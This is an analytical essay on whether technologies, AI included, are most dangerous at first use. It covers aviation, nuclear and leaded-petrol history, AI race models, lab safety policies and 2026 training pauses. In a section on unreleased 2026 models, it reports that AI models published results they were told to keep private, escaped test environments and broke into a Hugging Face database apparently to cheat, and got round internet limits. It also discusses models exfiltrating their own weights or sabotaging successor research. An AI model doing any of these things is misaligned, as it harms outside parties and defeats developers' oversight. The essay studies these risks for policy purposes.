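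Nuclear power shows a weaker decline. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, counted ten core meltdowns since 1955 and found that most came early, when few reactors were running. In their simplest model with a trend, the rate of meltdowns per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) falls by about 11 per cent a year. But including the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan more than triples that model's estimate for 2011, and it raises the estimated risk tenfold in the model they preferred. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* adds that many of the early meltdowns happened at experimental reactors, so some of the apparent improvement may come from a change in the kind of reactor.

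Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, left out military and experimental reactors. That left only four core meltdowns in 14,766 reactor-years, too few to show a trend, so they also studied smaller accidents. In one list, the yearly chance of an accident at a given reactor fell from 1 per cent in 1963 to 0.4 per cent in 2010, a factor of only 2.5, while the industry's experience grew more than 150-fold. In a shorter list, the chance didn't clearly fall.

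Airlines may have learned faster than reactor operators because they had more to learn from. They now operate more than 30 million jet flights a year, and a crash is easy to notice. The world has about 450 power reactors, and many years pass between serious accidents. How quickly a new technology becomes safer seems to depend on how often it fails, how visible the failures are and whether anyone has to investigate them.

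### Total harm

A technology can become safer per use and still do more total harm, because total harm also depends on how often people use it. If the risk per use halves in ten years while use triples, total harm rises by half.

Annual airliner deaths peaked in 1972, well after the steepest fall in the accident rate, because so many more people were flying. According to Boeing, commercial jets averaged about 510 onboard deaths a year from 1959 to 2015 and about 110 a year from 2016 to 2025. The recent figure excludes the Air India crash of June 2025, whose cause hadn't been settled when Boeing compiled its report, but including it wouldn't change the comparison much.

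Most of the cost of nuclear accidents came even later. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) estimated the cost of 174 accidents since 1946, counting damage, clean-up, evacuation and deaths. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the total. It happened more than half a century after the first reactor supplied electricity to a grid, and the oldest reactor at the site had been running for 40 years.

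Leaded petrol is the strongest case against the idea that most harm comes early. It went on sale in the United States in 1923. The next year five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and several cities and states banned the fuel. Sales stopped in 1925 while a government committee investigated. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, the makers improved conditions in their factories, and sales resumed. Production had become safer, but the number of cars burning the fuel grew for decades, and the lead in their exhaust damaged children's brains around the world. American use peaked around 1970. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

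The early deaths led people to fix the danger they could see. When a refinery worker becomes delirious within days, something at work is plainly the cause, but many things could explain why a child does slightly worse at school. AI could cause both kinds of harm. People will probably notice if a model breaks into another company's computers, but they may not notice if it slightly worsens the judgement of millions of users.

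Oil companies sold leaded petrol to anyone who wanted it, so none of its harm came from theft. Most of AI's harm may likewise come from products that developers sell legally.

### The first atomic bombs

Nuclear weapons provide most of the support for the idea that a technology's worst outcome is most likely at first use. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to start a nuclear reaction in its nitrogen, which could then spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. Teller and two other physicists set out the argument in full in 1946. They calculated that heated air would always lose energy as radiation faster than the reaction could supply it, though they recommended more work because the argument was complex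 and had little experimental support.

Some dangers exist mainly at the first attempt, such as the possibility that a nuclear bomb would ignite the air. Once one bomb had gone off without doing so, another country could test a similar bomb with much less to fear. Security against spies couldn't have reduced this risk, because whichever country tested a bomb first had to take it.

Smaller accidents followed. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, dropped a brick onto an assembly around a plutonium core and started a brief chain reaction. He died of radiation poisoning 25 days later. In May 1946 his colleague Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two parts of an assembly around the same core when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later, and the laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand. As in early aviation, people had handled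 a new technology in ways that soon looked reckless.

The worst harm from nuclear weapons was intentional. The United States destroyed Hiroshima three weeks after the first test and Nagasaki three days later, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Both attacks came when no other country had the bomb to retaliate with, so they seem to show that a dangerous technology is most dangerous in the hands of its first owner. The example is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to protect a leader's advantage, because the Americans had started their project partly from fear that a worse government would build the bomb first.

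The United States first used the atomic bomb during a world war, after its bombers had already killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night with ordinary incendiary bombs. It then kept its monopoly for four more years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, without another nuclear attack. The war probably explains the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki more than the monopoly does, though Japan might well have deterred them if it had had its own bomb.

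Physicists correctly predicted that the first atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, but nine years and dozens of tests later, that experience didn't prevent a serious mistake with a new design. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT and got 15 million, because a form of lithium that they had expected to do almost nothing took part in the reaction. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

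The worst-case harm from nuclear weapons also grew over time. In 1945 the United States had a few bombs. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads, most of them far more powerful, and a war between the superpowers could have killed hundreds of millions of people. All deaths from nuclear attack resulted from the 1945 bombings, but the danger was greatest decades later, when more than one country had a large arsenal.

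Civil technologies give even less support to the idea that first use is worst. The deadliest airline accident happened in 1977, when two Boeing 747s, each far larger than an early jet, collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The deadliest use of airliners came in 2001, when terrorists seized four of them and killed nearly 3,000 people. Aircraft were extremely reliable by then, but that gave no protection against hijackers, whose plan depended on working aircraft.

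With nuclear reactors, fewer small accidents didn't mean a smaller risk of disaster. Wheatley and colleagues found that the median cost of a costly accident fell from $283 million to $77 million after about 1980, but the most extreme accidents became relatively more common. They estimate that an accident costing more than a given amount has a 28 per cent chance of costing more than ten times that amount. They had only 59 such accidents since 1980 to work with, and better reporting of small accidents could explain part of the change. Still, a falling accident rate would be poor evidence that an AI developer had dealt with its worst risks.

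*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared engineers' forecasts of nuclear power accidents with the historical record and concluded that accidents costing over $1 billion were about a hundred times more frequent than forecast.

### The DNA scientists who stopped early

The first people to have a technology that looks dangerous sometimes stop before anything goes wrong. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents into a relative of the bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. He then led the call for the 1974 pause in such research.

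About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and the most dangerous were not to go ahead. The US government turned these ideas into guidelines the following year.

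The feared epidemic never came. The precautions may have prevented it, but it seems more likely that the risk was small to begin with. The government relaxed the guidelines within a few years as tests of the feared dangers gave reassuring results, and work with recombinant DNA then spread across the world without causing such an epidemic. By 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by altered bacteria.

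Asilomar is only partly encouraging for a cautious leader. The scientists delayed some experiments by perhaps two years and kept the public's trust, but they had overestimated the danger. A company that made the same mistake in a close race might lose its lead without preventing any harm. The pause also worked because nearly everyone who could do the experiments agreed to wait. We can learn little about theft from this example, because the scientists had published the basic methods and anyone with a good laboratory could use them.

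### How people choose their examples

The atomic bomb suggests that technologies are most dangerous when first used, but leaded petrol suggests the opposite. People also remember technologies because they caused disasters, so a fairer test would be to list important inventions before looking at what harm each had done. Most of them would probably turn out to have had no disastrous first use.

Long safety records are a biased sample, because only technologies that people kept using have them. Hydrogen-filled passenger airships never had the chance to become twice as safe every decade, because the business collapsed after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Jets and reactors stayed in use partly because their makers fixed enough of the early problems.

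Poor records can also create or hide a trend. Rose and Sweeting found 13 known accidents per thousand reactor-years in the United States and fewer than four elsewhere. They couldn't tell whether American reactors were less safe or Americans reported more of their accidents. The Soviet Union hid a major 1957 explosion at a nuclear site for decades. Nuclear power has improved more than the accident lists suggest if they omit many early accidents, and less if they omit recent ones.

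The most serious bias affects the worst outcomes. If the first atomic test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to record it. No technology has yet killed everyone at first use, but this is weak evidence that none could, because survivors would see the same history whether the danger had been small or they had been lucky.

The historical cases are better at showing how danger changes than at predicting when AI will be most dangerous. They suggest looking at how quickly failures come to light, how fast use grows and whether newer versions can do more damage than older ones. On the last point, AI looks more like nuclear weapons than passenger jets.

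### Why the danger could peak in the middle

In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, asks how much safety work a technology needs at each level of capability. He measures this "safety tax" as a ratio to the work that has gone into making the technology more capable. A safety tax of 10 per cent means ten cents spent on safety for every dollar spent on capability.

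Some problems need little further work once someone solves them. Builders pay a little more per building for fire-resistant materials, but they don't need to keep inventing new ones. Other problems continue for as long as the technology changes, as in computer security, where each new kind of system gives attackers new openings. Most technologies probably have problems of both kinds.

Cotton-Barratt argues that the required tax will usually rise and then fall as a technology matures. A weak technology can't do much harm, so it needs little safety work. A fully mature technology may be extremely dangerous, but by then researchers know how to make it safe and developers only have to apply that knowledge. Between these stages, developers must work out which precautions are needed as well as take them, so the tax is likely to be highest then. A technology could also have several peaks, or none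 if the safety research finished early.

He thinks the danger from AI will probably peak with mild to moderate superintelligence, meaning systems somewhat better than people at most mental work but far from the limit of what AI could become. His general argument suggests why. The first AI systems with a dangerous capability can do real damage, but people can still understand much of what they do and correct their mistakes. Somewhat superhuman systems could do far more harm while researchers may still be learning to control them. If humanity gets through that period, much of the basic research will be done, and more advanced AI may help with the rest.

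The tax measures the safety work a technology needs, so danger arises when developers do less than that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer always spends 20 cents on safety for each dollar on capability. If early systems need 5 cents, mildly superintelligent ones need 60 and mature ones need 15, the developer is safe with early and mature systems but spends far too little on mildly superintelligent ones. A good record with early systems would then be weak evidence of how it would cope later. Anthropic's restraint with Mythos in April 2026, for example, is evidence about how it behaved when the tax was fairly low.

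This argument doesn't make it less important who leads. Some developer will be the first to build a mildly superintelligent system, just as one was first to build a model that could find thousands of software flaws. Whoever leads when the danger peaks will have to do safety research that later developers can copy if they want to. But the argument does suggest that the leader's character may matter most years after the first dangerous capability appears, by which time the lead may have changed hands several times.

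Cotton-Barratt recognises that the height of the peak is very uncertain, and its position is uncertain too. The argument also depends on safety research eventually catching up. If controlling AI is more like computer security than fireproofing, the required tax may never fall much, and the danger will last as long as developers keep building stronger systems.

### The unreleased models of 2026

Two of the most striking AI accidents so far happened before the public could use the models involved. OpenAI disclosed both within two days in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In one, OpenAI had told an unreleased model to keep its test results private, but the model got onto the internet and published them. In the other, models taking a hacking test left their test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database,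 apparently to cheat. One of these models was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, and another was a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't on board. The comparison fits the idea that each use of a technology is riskiest early on. These models were new, their developer was still finding out what they could do, and one of them lacked protections that customers' versions have. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tests ended without trouble, so outsiders can't work out an accident rate or tell whether it is falling.

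The models were new, but OpenAI had been building language models for years, and its early ones couldn't have broken into anything. The accidents happened once models were capable enough to cause them, which fits Cotton-Barratt's rising curve better than the simple claim that a technology is most dangerous when new.

The July incidents did little total harm compared with what a widely used product could do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of an AI method from its slower adoption by people and organisations, and argues that AI is spreading slowly in safety-critical areas. On that view, society should have time to deal with most harms as AI spreads. The July incidents are an exception, because Hugging Face didn't have to adopt the models to be attacked by them.

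Developers also use their models heavily before selling them. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. A model doing that work could introduce errors into the experiments that shape its successors, either because it had aims of its own or because it went too far in following its instructions. The most harmful early use of an AI system might therefore happen inside the company that built it, months before outsiders knew it existed.

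Aviation became safer partly because investigators published the causes of crashes, so every airline could learn from them. AI has nothing comparable yet. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the incident with the published test results. California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of their internal models, but they can do so privately. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thought that even the attack on Hugging Face would apparently not be reportable under California, New York or Illinois law. If that is right, other developers could repeat these mistakes, and AI accidents might take longer to become rare than air crashes did.

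### What protection from thieves would have prevented

Security against theft wouldn't have prevented either of the July incidents, because OpenAI was running the models itself. It also wouldn't have saved Daghlian or Slotin, corrected the forecast for Castle Bravo or stopped the attack on Hiroshima. When the danger comes from the first owner's mistakes or choices, only the owner's caution or intervention by someone with authority over the owner can reduce it.

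Security helps more against harms that grow with the number of people who hold a technology. Some models that a company uses internally would appeal to a malicious thief because they are more capable than anything on sale and may lack safeguards. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* points out that a developer might make such a model by accident, or deliberately for safety research, and that somebody might then steal it. Good security could keep a dangerous experimental model from being stolen and used as a weapon, provided that it starts before release and guards against the company's own staff as well as outsiders.

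Theft can also recreate the dangers of a new technology for a second owner. The newcomers to American aviation flew familiar jets and still had a much higher average death rate. A thief would acquire in one day a model its developer spent months learning to handle. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the thief's capability would jump without matching safety work. The thief might also steal some of the developer's safety work, but may not use it if in a hurry.

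A second copy of a model adds less danger if the model itself has harmful aims, much as the first atomic test settled most of the question of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Preventing theft is most useful against deliberate misuse, because even a mature, reliable model is dangerous when its new owner wants to do harm. Preventing theft also helps slow the growth of rival arsenals, as better protection might have done when Soviet spies took American bomb designs.

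A capable model might copy its own weights to computers that its developer doesn't control, and the developer would then have lost control of the weights, as it would if a spy had stolen them. Limits on what can leave the company's systems could hinder both the spy and the model. They would do little about a model that misbehaves without copying its weights elsewhere, so a developer worried about first use would also have to monitor what its models do on its own systems.

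## Whether being ahead makes a developer more careful

Security against theft can protect a developer's lead, which might give the developer time to be careful, though it can't make the developer monitor its own models. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped in 2019 that a lead would allow more care, and Aschenbrenner's case for protecting the American lead relied on the same idea. If they are right, protecting almost any leader's lead would make that leader safer.

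### How much safety a lead can buy

In the earlier example of a race, a cautious team always gave up 0.2 of its score. Armstrong and colleagues instead let each team choose its own level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

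Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", or how much it dislikes a rival's win. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader's capability is higher than the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has two options:

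- It can overtake. To get the higher score it must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff is also just below *s* − Δ.
- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the second team expects (1 − *e*)*s*.

The rival benefits from overtaking if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e* and still win. If it chooses a higher level, its rival lowers its own safety level and wins the race. Once the lead Δ is as large as *e*, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

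With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.2 without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If it chose 0.3 instead, the second team could overtake with a safety level just under 0.2 and expect a payoff of nearly 0.2, compared with 0.15 if the leader won. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 40 per cent without any change in the leader's character.

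Suppose theft would cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.1. If enmity (*e*) stays the same, preventing the theft raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.6. But Jordan argued that security makes winning more valuable, and a secure prize that goes entirely to the winner could raise *e* to 1. The leader's safety would then rise only to 0.3, which removes three-quarters of the benefit. If theft would have cut the lead only to 0.2, security would lower the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.3. In this model, security makes the leader more careful only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

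Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calculated that the second team in the same race chooses a safety level of (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, which is always lower than the leader's and falls to zero at maximum enmity. When the lead (Δ) is 0.1 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.2 and the follower 0.1. The leader is then twice as careful as its rival but still has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

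### More rivals and more information

Adding teams makes a race more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can know too much. They compared races in which teams know every team's capability, only their own, or none. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with maximum enmity and capabilities spread between 0 and 2.

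| What teams know about capability | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's have little to gain from cutting corners, so they choose complete safety. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind it has to hurry. When teams know only their own capability, the weak teams take the risks. In that case, adding teams can make the race safer if capability matters enough to who wins, since a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals.

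A lead doesn't make a team more careful if the team can't see it. In the two-team race where each team knows only its own capability, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5 whether its rival is level with it or far behind. AI companies know a little more than that about their rivals, since they can test one another's released models but not the unreleased ones. A company that is a year ahead but fears a secret project elsewhere may behave as if it had no lead.

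In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, which makes close races especially dangerous. Emery and colleagues added luck, using a number *m*, which they call decisiveness, to set how much a better score improves a team's chance of winning. A team that scores 0.1 higher than its only rival wins about 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 2, 65 per cent when *m* is 6 and more than 99 per cent when *m* is 50. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a team's chances less, so teams generally take more precautions.

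Luck also changes how information about rivals' capabilities affects safety. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a later version of the same work, explains that when capabilities are revealed, some competitors discover that they are far apart and relax, while others discover that they are close and race harder. In an example from the 2022 draft, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. If progress in AI is fairly unpredictable, a leader may therefore make the race safer by letting others see how far ahead it is, which is a reason to guard a model's weights without hiding what the model can do.

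The 2022 draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Both teams become less careful as the total risk depends more on the losing team's precautions, partly because each can rely on the other's efforts. Dropping the assumption makes the model fit AI better, since a company in second place can also build a system that escapes or helps terrorists, however careful the leader is.

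### Rivals who are behind but not beaten

In these models each team chooses its level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models a race in which two states move through three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology. Along the way, each state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version gives the best chance of winning but is also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the third level can use the technology safely.

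The effect of a lead depends on the trailing state. If it is too weak to win even by cutting corners, it waits, and the race is safer than a tie would be. If neither state would mind losing much, both may wait until they have mastered the technology, and there is no disaster. But if the trailing state is fairly capable and would hate to lose, it gambles on technology it barely understands. Catching up would make it more careful, because it could then get the same performance from a version it understood better.

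If the leader expects its rival to gamble, it may take more risks itself, using a more dangerous version of its own AI to end the race before the rival causes a disaster. In that case, being ahead makes a state less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can always deter its rival by choosing the right level of safety, but here it can't, because the rival might succeed by luck whatever the leader does.

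Protecting a lead with good security could add to the danger, because it could keep a hostile rival slightly behind, which is the most dangerous position in the paper's model. Letting the rival steal an AI system wouldn't necessarily be safer. In the paper's model, a state becomes careful by understanding the technology better, and stolen weights would give it the ability without much of the understanding. The authors suggest that other countries might reduce the danger either by helping the weaker state catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that its rival gives up. They think reducing the hostility between the two states may be better still, because doing so never makes the race more dangerous in their model.

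They also found that making a technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if each use has less than a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above that level, the state that is behind can hold off, and above about 20 per cent the leader can too. Both states become more careful because the technology is more dangerous, even though the gap between them hasn't changed. An accident could have the same effect if it convinced everyone that a technology was riskier than they had thought.

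### The pull of the prize

Gan attributes AI companies' hurry to impatience, the danger that each company imposes on the others, and the contest for a commercial prize. In his main example, three identical companies race through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. If all three followed a common rule, they would take 69 months.

He compares how much one more month of delay would have to improve safety before each company accepted it. He measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.0025, which equals the loss from getting the benefits of AI a month later. A racing company accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least about 0.083. Of the difference, 0.005 arises because each company bears only a third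 of the danger it creates, and 0.075 comes from the contest.

If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe in this example would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. If each company instead bore all the danger its own research created but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall to 33 per cent. The contest explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule when the danger is smaller, averaging 44 per cent if racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 65 per cent in the main example. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing companies spend half their computing power on research, so the model can't be used to confirm that real companies race for this reason.

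The chance of catastrophe also depends heavily on the number of competitors. With two companies instead of three, it is 53 per cent. With four, it is 81 per cent, and each company spends as much on research as the model allows.

Gan's model assumes identical companies, so his results don't show what a lead would do. But his formula for the chance of winning the prize also works for unequal companies. It gives a company that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other a 55 per cent chance, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level. In a level race, the contest makes each month saved worth about 2.5 per cent of everything a company expects to gain. By the same formula, that falls to 2.1 per cent for a company a year ahead and 1.3 per cent for one two years ahead. A one-year lead would therefore reduce the pressure to hurry only slightly. A two-year lead would halve it,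 but the race doesn't last that long.

In all the models, a lead can allow a developer to be more careful, but the models differ on how large the lead must be and whether the developer would use it that way. They also assume that developers know the risks and calculate correctly, so evidence of how people behave in a race is useful too.

### An experiment with paired players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes an online game, run between 2024 and 2025, in which each player managed a company in a technology race against one other player. The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs.

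In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, which the players shared if they tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk rose in proportion to the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

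A player can gain a lot in this game by cutting a few corners. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average under the rules, and the maximum risk is 60 per cent. If both players always choose Safe, they split the prize. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize, with less than a 7 per cent risk of losing it.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe in 64 per cent of rounds when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and in 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose it. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to each other.

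The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In the fullest statistical model, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a round in which both players chose Safe would choose it about 65 per cent of the time if the opponent had chosen Unsafe instead.

The effect of position was weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further ahead would lower a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43 per cent. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though that could easily be chance. Even in the fullest version, the estimates suggest that being further ahead made players who had just chosen Unsafe a little more likely to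 choose it again.

Players progressed only through their Safe and Unsafe choices, so a player could get one step ahead only by choosing Unsafe two more times than the opponent. This made the leaders the more reckless players, which would partly hide any calming effect of being ahead. A real company can also get ahead through better researchers or more computing power.

The game also differs from AI development in that a setback hurt only the winner, so a player who chose Unsafe put nobody else at risk. The researchers never varied the competition, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without a rival. It gives fair evidence that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but very little evidence that a lead makes people careful.

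### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies that take competitors into account. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, the company would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them.

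Anthropic's condition resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result, since the company promises as much caution as its lead allows. OpenAI's exception resembles the imitation in the experiment, since the company may be less careful if a rival is careless. A long lead would help under either policy, because it would satisfy Anthropic's condition, and OpenAI's exception couldn't apply if no rival had a comparable system to release.

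Both policies therefore give people who care about safety a reason to protect these companies from theft. They also show that a small lead may be worth little. Anthropic has to judge for itself whether its lead is significant, and admitting that it is would cost the company money. Under OpenAI's exception, one careless competitor could lead the company to weaken safeguards it would otherwise have kept.

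Anthropic's handling of the first Claude and of Mythos fits the idea that a lead permits restraint. It held both back while it was ahead. By June 2026, OpenAI had also made a large advance in hacking, and Anthropic was selling a successor to Mythos. But the successor had new safeguards, so competition may not have been the reason Anthropic released it.

### What led companies to pause in 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of that month. In September it stopped training its latest models again, following further incidents in which agents got round limits on their internet access or probed government websites. It said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations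 during tests, reported at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Each of these pauses followed an incident, and none began because a company had noticed that it was comfortably ahead. Both companies slowed down after their own AI models misbehaved, whichever of them was leading that summer, which suggests that evidence of danger mattered more than who was ahead. Stafford and colleagues' model would predict this if the incidents convinced developers that their newest systems were riskier than they had thought.

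But a lead may have made it easier to stop. In August OpenAI had an unreleased model, Astra, that would soon get the highest score yet on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Losing two weeks hurts a company less when it already has its next product. OpenAI released Astra within a week of restarting its largest training run. To separate the two explanations, one would need to see whether a company that was clearly behind stopped for as long after an equally serious incident.

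Embarrassment and fear of regulation could also explain the pauses. A company whose agents have attacked another business has to reassure customers and officials whether or not it is ahead. If these were the main reasons, publicity did more for safety than being ahead did, and an incident that stayed secret might not have led to a pause.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, points to the same conclusion. He gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in building better AI, and neither is about being ahead. He also published the essay after OpenAI had released Astra. He mentioned the lead over China only as a limit on how far companies could slow down, and he didn't offer to have Anthropic slow its research alone. Anthropic did promise on its own to give outside evaluators access, but that would slow it much less than a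 pause would.

Amodei's reasoning suggests that an incident gives a developer a reason to pause, while its lead determines how long it can pause without being overtaken. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, so they show little about how a developer would behave if making a system safe took a year.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks that those controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

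These commitments apply whether a company is ahead or behind, so they avoid the weakness of a promise that depends on a lead. But they are voluntary. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, though its text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Gan's model can be used to estimate how much such oversight could achieve without a limit on speed. If it led every company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. Companies would offset part of the benefit by racing faster. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. The model doesn't show whether the audits would raise the share devoted to safety that much, or how well auditors would spot a dangerous system.

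The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Competition lawyers may object to these meetings, which could also show the companies how close they are to one another. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' analysis, this knowledge would reduce the pressure to race if one company were well ahead, but could increase it if several were level. Even if the accord's four layers were compulsory, a company that was well ahead could still use its lead for either more testing or a faster release.

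## How long a lead lasts and how it is lost

A company that is well ahead can use its lead for testing, but only until others catch up. Some will catch up without stealing anything, because training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper every year. Security can therefore preserve a lead only until others catch up on their own.

### How old capabilities spread while the leader finds new ones

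Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of this process. In it, developers buy computation and use it to train a capable AI system. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better training methods produce more capability from the same computation. The researchers call the combined effect compute efficiency.

As efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model each year (the performance effect), which benefits the biggest spender too. By the time a smaller developer can afford last year's best model, the biggest spender can probably train a better one, perhaps with dangerous capabilities that nobody has seen before. A company can therefore stay ahead even if others eventually gain every capability it discovers.

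Training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computation for GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. In both cases, the cost fell by a factor of three to four each year.

If costs fall by a factor of *g* each year, a follower with 1/*R* of the leader's budget can afford the leader's current model after ln *R* / ln *g* years.

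| Follower's budget, compared with the leader's | Delay if costs fall threefold a year | Delay if costs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 months | 5 months |
| A tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

The model treats computation as the main thing that determines how capable a system is. It also starts from three simplifying assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues then relax:

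- Each developer's budget stays the same. In practice the biggest spenders have raised theirs fastest, which makes each new model harder to match. But followers' budgets can grow too. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget doubles its spending every year while costs fall threefold, it arrives after 1.3 years instead of 2.1.
- Everyone gets each improvement in efficiency at the same time. Leading companies actually keep many of their methods secret, and some design their own chips, so followers may take longer than the table suggests.
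- Developers can use only models that they trained themselves. Dropping this assumption shortens the delay, because people can also rent a model, download one or steal one.

The leader's advantage can also end if further improvements stop making models more useful. Software for reading handwritten digits was over 99 per cent accurate by the early 2000s, so further spending achieved little and others could catch up completely. Some dangerous capabilities may have a similar ceiling. Once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a known pathogen, a better model may not make that attack much easier, and the leader's newer models would matter mainly for defence.

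### What the measurements show

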